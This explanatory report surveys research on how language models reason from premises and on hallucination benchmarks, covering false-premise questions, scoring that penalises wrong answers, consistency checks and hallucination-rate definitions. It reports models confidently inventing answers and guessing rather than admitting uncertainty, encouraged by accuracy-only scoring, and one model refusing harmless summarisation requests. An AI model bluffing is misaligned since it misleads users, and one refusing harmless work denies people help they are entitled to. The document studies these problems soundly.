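GPT-4 mostly understood the changed rule. When asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. Sixteen worked examples raised its score on base-9 addition to 88.4%, so it could learn the procedure but didn't apply it reliably from a description alone. All four models in the study tended to do better on logic problems when the right verdict on the conclusion matched their beliefs about the real world. The logic results are better evidence that beliefs were interfering, because adding in an unfamiliar base is arguably harder in itself.

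Models also often adopted a premise they were given. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave GPT-3 and four older models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages" as the next word. In a large set of such items, GPT-3 gave a higher probability to the word that fitted the supposition 71.3% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time when the text began with a true statement, such as that cats are carnivores.

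That looks like reasoning from a premise, but a model could also give the same answer by associating "vegetarians" with "cabbages". The team therefore kept the supposition but began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the sensible choice. GPT-3 still chose the word that fitted the supposition 28.0% of the time. The rate for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, barely changed, from 61.4% to 57.3%. GPT-3's rate changed much less on a small set of handwritten items, from 68.8% to 56.2%.

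Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used linear probes that estimate whether a statement is true to look for similar effects in the activations of Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models. Each prompt contained a premise describing a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", a label marking the premise as correct or incorrect, and then a second statement, such as "The children are wet".

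One probe on Llama 2 7B gave statements that followed from a premise an average probability of 0.51 without the premise, 0.90 when the prompt called the premise correct, and 0.81 when the prompt called it incorrect. The last figure may be high partly because the probe's training data included only premises marked correct. On school science questions, the same type of probe did better, averaging 0.50 without the premise, 0.92 when it was called correct, and 0.60 when it was called incorrect.

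Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often had about as much effect as the real premise. For probes trained with premises, irrelevant text had roughly 40% to 80% as much effect as the real premise. A developer who sees a model's internal estimate change after adding an assumption should therefore check how much it changes after adding irrelevant text.

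The team distinguished between a model accepting what the prompt asserts and relying on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions depended more than the pretrained version on whether the prompt described the premise as correct. Post-training may therefore make a model more likely to take a statement as given, even against its own estimate. Hypothetical questions require this, but it is a risk when the user has made a mistake.

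Reasoning from a premise also differs from predicting how one's own answer would change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this second ability in seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, a model predicted whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. It then had to change these details so that it would have made the opposite prediction. The researchers gave the altered details to the same model in a fresh conversation to check whether its prediction changed.

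The models' changes usually reversed their predictions, but only because the changes were huge. When o3 had to choose a house that it would price above the threshold, in 46% of cases it chose the largest one allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. Such a change reveals very little about what determined the original prediction. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In a similar task about people's incomes, only 36% of these small changes reversed the prediction on average.

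Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 was always right when asked to pick the nearest of four altered houses. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt by the model to predict its own behaviour. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on small changes only from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But changing an assumption and running the model again is a more reliable way to see how the answer depends on that assumption than asking the model what it would have said.

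### Questions with a false premise

In all these tests, the researcher knows that the added statement may be false, but users often include a false statement without realizing it. Someone might ask what Marie Curie said in her 1950 Nobel lecture, though she died in 1934. Steven Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT in the Avianca case had the same flaw. The model should accept the premise if a user writes "Suppose that Curie gave a lecture in 1950", but it should point out the mistake if the user leaves out "suppose".

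In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu measured how often a small, widely used model fails to do this. Apple builds the model into its devices and makes it available to app developers. It has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the device, often with no larger model or moderator to check its answers. The researchers asked it 110 questions with false premises and 150 similar questions that had real answers. A response passed if it declined to answer or challenged the premise.

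| Model | Confident invented answers to false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3% |

In this test, Apple's model declined only 0.7% of the questions that had real answers, so it tended to answer almost anything. In another test, it refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts, while the other three models refused none. Making it more cautious in general would therefore probably reduce wrong answers but increase refusals of harmless requests.

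The comparison with the other models is less certain than the figure for Apple's model. Apple's software made its model answer in a fixed structure, while the other models ran on a hosted service. The fixed structure suppressed reasoning on a mathematics test, and it may also have made it harder for the model to object to a question. But the gaps are large and hardly changed when the team varied how the other models selected words. The results come from small models, so they don't show how often leading chatbots accept false premises.

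Users had little chance of spotting the invented answers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). Pandey and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones, using 15 features a reader could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. The classifier did slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55).

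Repeated sampling, in which the system draws several answers to each question and abstains when they disagree, worked much better. In the test, it cut confident inventions from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the questions the system still answered from 43% to 83%. When no true answer exists, the model has nothing to recall, so the details it invents tend to change from one sample to the next. The method still misses inventions that the model repeats, as semantic entropy does. Abstaining also doesn't tell the user that the premise was false, so they may ask the same question elsewhere.

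## OpenAI's experiments with scoring that penalises wrong answers

A system that abstains when its answers disagree also withholds some right answers, so on a test that counts only right answers, it scores lower than the same model would by guessing every time. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots still state falsehoods, despite the many known ways to reduce them, partly because developers choose between models using scores that reward guessing. In November 2025 the team asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer (DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy"), and none said it didn't know.

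### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. One asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. Developers often quote only the share of right answers, which the test's creators didn't intend.

In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. For the *Nature* paper they repeated the comparison, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to always make a best guess.

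| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's announcement | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, instruction to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, instruction to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

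In the announcement's figures, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but is wrong almost three times as often. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give GPT-5-mini a score of −4 out of 100 and o4-mini a score of −51.

In the rerun, with the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, adding about six right answers and 56 wrong ones. So it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy rose above o4-mini's, which suggests that o4-mini's earlier lead came from more guessing rather than more knowledge.

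### How popular tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is on four well-known leaderboards, which together use ten tests. Two of the leaderboards combine existing tests, such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a set of hard competition mathematics problems. Of the other two, one uses only SWE-bench, a programming test, and the other uses only Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Nine of the ten tests give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

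The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but it may also favour bluffing. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

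Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this is a poor substitute for counting false answers. A model that always states 0% confidence has perfect calibration if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration if they are all right. Kalai and colleagues add that many users ignore warnings that an answer is low-confidence, so it may be better to withhold such answers.

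The survey covers only a small selection of tests, mostly as they stood in June 2025. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which give credit for recognizing uncertainty. For example, a test of social bias includes questions where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. But most people see only the headline scores, which came mainly from tests that reward guessing.

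The claim that these scores keep hallucinations going is based on incentives. Developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so they will tend to select whatever raises the scores. Kalai and colleagues didn't develop two versions of a model under different scoring systems to see which hallucinated more. The closest evidence is that Damani and colleagues made a model much better calibrated by changing its training reward, but a training reward affects a model far more directly than a public leaderboard does.

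### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
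| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, an answer that has a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With no penalty, the threshold for answering is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, the same scores as under a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues rewarded abstention in their main experiment because the threshold is easier to see that way.

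Some school and university entrance exams have long penalised wrong answers, and in 1970 C. K. Chow published a theory of when a classifier should decline to decide. Tests of language models have usually either had no such penalties or left them out of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They want developers to do this in the main existing tests rather than add a separate test for hallucinations, which would have little influence alongside hundreds of accuracy scores.

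To do well at every penalty, a model has to estimate its chance of being right well enough to tell whether it is above 50%, 75% or 90%, though it doesn't have to state its confidence.

### Answering twice and comparing the answers

In February 2026 the team tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA. It used a deliberately simple way of reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
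2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

This is a minimal form of the checks based on repeated answers, and like them it misses errors that the model repeats. The table gives the average score per question, first for the model alone and then with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
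|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rates can be calculated from the first two columns. Without the check, GPT-5 got 49% right and scored 0.05, so 44% of its replies were wrong. With the check, 42% were right and 14% wrong. The check removed about four wrong answers for each right one. The ratio was about three to one for Claude, between two and three to one for Grok, and two to one for Gemini.

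Most users would probably welcome that trade on questions of fact, but the check lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. Grok 4 without the check scores 0.49, even though it is wrong 47% of the time. On accuracy alone, a company that adopted the check would therefore look worse than a competitor that didn't. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, which gives the developer a reason to use it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that better scoring could help existing methods spread.

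The second column complicates the case for open rubrics, because a penalty of 1 also favours the check when the model isn't told about the penalty. The gain from the check is then larger than when the model is told, except for Gemini, where it is the same. With the check in place, stating the penalty adds only 0.02 to 0.05, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a penalty rather than from disclosing it.

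Stating the scoring also makes models easier to compare. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5, but it abstained on about a third of them. When both models were told to guess, the gap shrank to four points, which suggests that ordinary accuracy had greatly understated Claude's knowledge.

Abstaining made no sense when the model was instructed to guess, so the team replaced the consistency check with a prompt that chose the better of the two answers. The gains of one or two points under that instruction therefore come from a different method. The consistency check also takes two answers and a judgement instead of one answer, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the extra computation, which might lead a developer to reject the check even if it scored better.

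### Overconfidence at penalties of 3 and 9

The team also stated penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative average scores at both penalties, whereas answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero.

A negative score shows how far the models were from following the rule. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions at a penalty of 3 and gets 42 right and 18 wrong. Its score is 42 − 54 = −12, and 70% of its answers are right. At this penalty, the score is negative whenever fewer than 75% of the answers given are right. A model that judged its chances accurately and answered only when they were above 75% would get more than 75% of its answers right. At a penalty of 9, the cutoff for a negative score is 90%.

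Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may have overestimated how reliable their answers were, which would fit the many studies in which models state 95% confidence in wrong answers. Or they may have estimated their chances of being right reasonably well but failed to apply the threshold. These scores can't separate the two explanations. The check improved the scores at both penalties, so the second answers contained information about the risk of error that the models had not used when deciding to answer.

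### Objections to open rubrics

An obvious objection is that a model could learn to be careful when a test states a penalty for wrong answers but keep guessing with ordinary users, who rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rubric are closer to real use. They reply that people also guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know which situation they are in, and that stating the rubric lets a model learn the same distinction.

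They also suggest testing whether models can judge how harmful an error would be without being told. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. A test could apply different hidden penalties to wrong answers to the two questions and reward models that were more careful about the lift. However, somebody has to decide how harmful each error is. Developers could avoid this by stating a penalty in the instructions they attach to every conversation in, say, a medical app, although the experiment didn't test that.

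Another objection is that the scoring has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "I would guess 1887" counts as an answer, so if the year is wrong it is penalised as much as a flat assertion. Kim and colleagues, however, wouldn't count such a hedged answer as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately kept the scheme simple and that later tests should handle hedged answers. They cite the BlenderBot study as an example of what those tests would need to measure. The reward used by Damani and colleagues already gives credit for appropriate doubt, but it requires a numerical confidence estimate with every answer.

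In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem won't disappear as models become more accurate, even with web search. They acknowledge that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, but say real users will always ask some questions that nobody can answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Scoring by accuracy still rewards guessing on those questions.

### What "hallucination rate" means

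The company Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best-known current tests that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. A model that always abstains scores zero.

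The site also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Because the formula leaves out right answers, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

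In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. In June, the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) gave its hallucination rate as 86%, citing the same site. The two figures are compatible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, there were 43 of these. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 of them (86%), and abstained or gave partial answers on only about 6.

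News reports sometimes misstate what a hallucination rate measures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) says that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the rate is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The article also says the model is among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, at most 55% of its replies were not correct, and it hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all questions, which is less than the headline suggests.

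Under this definition, learning more can also raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%. It then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, but still makes the same 10 errors. With only 10 abstentions left, its rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50%.

A model with little knowledge can also have a very low rate if it rarely attempts an answer. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. The site listed much larger models at 12% and above. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy.

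### Errors and abstentions in late 2026

When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 13 points and Claude 4.1 Opus second with 4.8. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67. The improvement is larger than it looks because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

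Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right. Its score of 67 means about 12% of its replies were wrong and about 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or roughly 57%, even though it leads the table. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. But its score was below the top three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 65%, and it must have left about a third or more of the questions without a full answer.

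Which of the two is more reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 scores higher if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but Carbon scores higher if a wrong answer loses four times as many, assuming Carbon answers at least 45% correctly.

Two of Anthropic's models show the same tradeoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The additional answers must therefore have been right only about half the time. Mythos 5.1 would score higher than Mythos 5 on accuracy but lower with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

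According to a summary by hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% of hard questions written by Anthropic staff correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right on the same questions. Anthropic's main measure on these tests is right answers minus wrong ones, so at least one leading developer now reports a score that penalizes guessing.

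Abstention also counts towards a widely quoted overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, lists the weights for version 5.0. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total, and the "non-hallucination rate" contributes 5%. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but a model's overall score can fall when the model improves. If Fable 5.2 turned one abstention in every hundred questions into a right answer, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. However, its hallucination rate would rise from 12 ÷ 21 to 12 ÷ 20, so it would lose about 0.14 points and its overall score would fall slightly. Using right answers minus wrong ones would avoid the problem.

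### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

These tests use difficult questions, where a model may lack the fact. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports how often current models fail on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four, each with an original question and three close variations. The team tested 18 models from leading developers.

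The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to get every variation in a prompt family right on every repeated try, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. It therefore failed at least once in nearly 8% of the families. Faisal describes this as failing nearly 8% of the time, but the model's error rate on a single try was 4% or less.

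The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions, because the team kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. The benchmark measures consistency rather than abstention, so it doesn't show whether models recognize when they are likely to fail.

Many of the remaining errors on easy questions seem to come and go. All five of the top models scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which gives credit for succeeding at least once. Answering twice can catch these intermittent errors. Errors in reading pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.
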